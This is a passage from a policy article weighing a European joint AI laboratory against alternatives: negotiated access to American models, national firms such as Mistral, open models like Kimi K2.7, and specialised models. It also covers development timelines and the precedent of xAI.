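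A slow research programme would do the laboratory more lasting damage than a late start. If governments spent two years negotiating, members would go two more years without protection, but researchers could begin with the open models and methods then available, so their first model need not be two years out of date. A team that fixes its design and then takes two years to finish, however, will release an old model every time.

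Leicht expects a first model within months of the first large computers coming into use. It would be a few months behind the frontier, and a frontier model would follow about two years after the project's launch. Of the joint projects in the table, only OpenEuroLLM produced a result within two years, and its model was far from the frontier. But a private company, xAI, has come close to what Leicht expects. Elon Musk founded it in 2023, and in February 2025 it released a model that competed with the leaders. It had one owner who could decide quickly and spend enormous sums. By June 2026, Leicht notes, xAI was renting computing capacity to Anthropic, which he takes as a sign that there is little money to be made from second-best models.

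A consortium would save some time by starting under a temporary agreement and renting computers, but not much if its members took months to approve each expansion or waited for the gigafactories to open.

### What else the governments could do

In a statement published by the Science Media Center, Thorsten Holz of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy argues that digital sovereignty means being able to use critical technology during a conflict, not making everything at home. Governments have several cheaper ways to work towards that.

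America's allies could negotiate access to American models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute does not believe Europe can compete with models such as Fable 5. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, he recommends contracts linked to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. This makes sense if American companies need foreign customers, sites and electricity, and if cut-offs in access stay short. The agreement would have to bind the American government as well as the companies, and the G7 talks in June produced no such promise. An ally would be safer with a copy of the model in its own data centre and the right to keep running it during a dispute, but Washington would have to trust that ally with the weights.

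A government could also support a national company such as Mistral, and could start at once without other governments' approval. This suits a state that can afford on its own the models it needs, which in practice means models some way behind the frontier. Several national companies would give Europe more choice, though each would repeat much of the others' work. Despite his doubts about followers, Leicht supports encouraging such companies through ordinary economic policy.

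Open models suit users who can accept a delay of some months and want to run AI on their own machines. In Anthropic's tests, Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open models, found the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found in the Amazon report. The tests were narrow, and Anthropic wanted to show that the flaws were easy to find, but the result suggests that open models are already useful for some security work. Hein warns that commercial companies may stop releasing their weights.

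Specialised models make most sense where a country or company has data that others lack, such as hospital records or measurements from its own factories. A team can often adapt an open model to work with such data for a tiny fraction of what a frontier laboratory spends. But a system built to read medical scans cannot replace a general model that writes software or looks for weaknesses in computer networks.

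The case for a consortium becomes stronger if these alternatives fail together, for example if the United States withholds its best models for years and open models fall too far behind for work that governments consider essential. Its members would also need a secure supply of chips and be willing to keep paying after a disappointing first model. The June order made a long cut-off easier to imagine, but the cut-off that governments experienced lasted less than three weeks.
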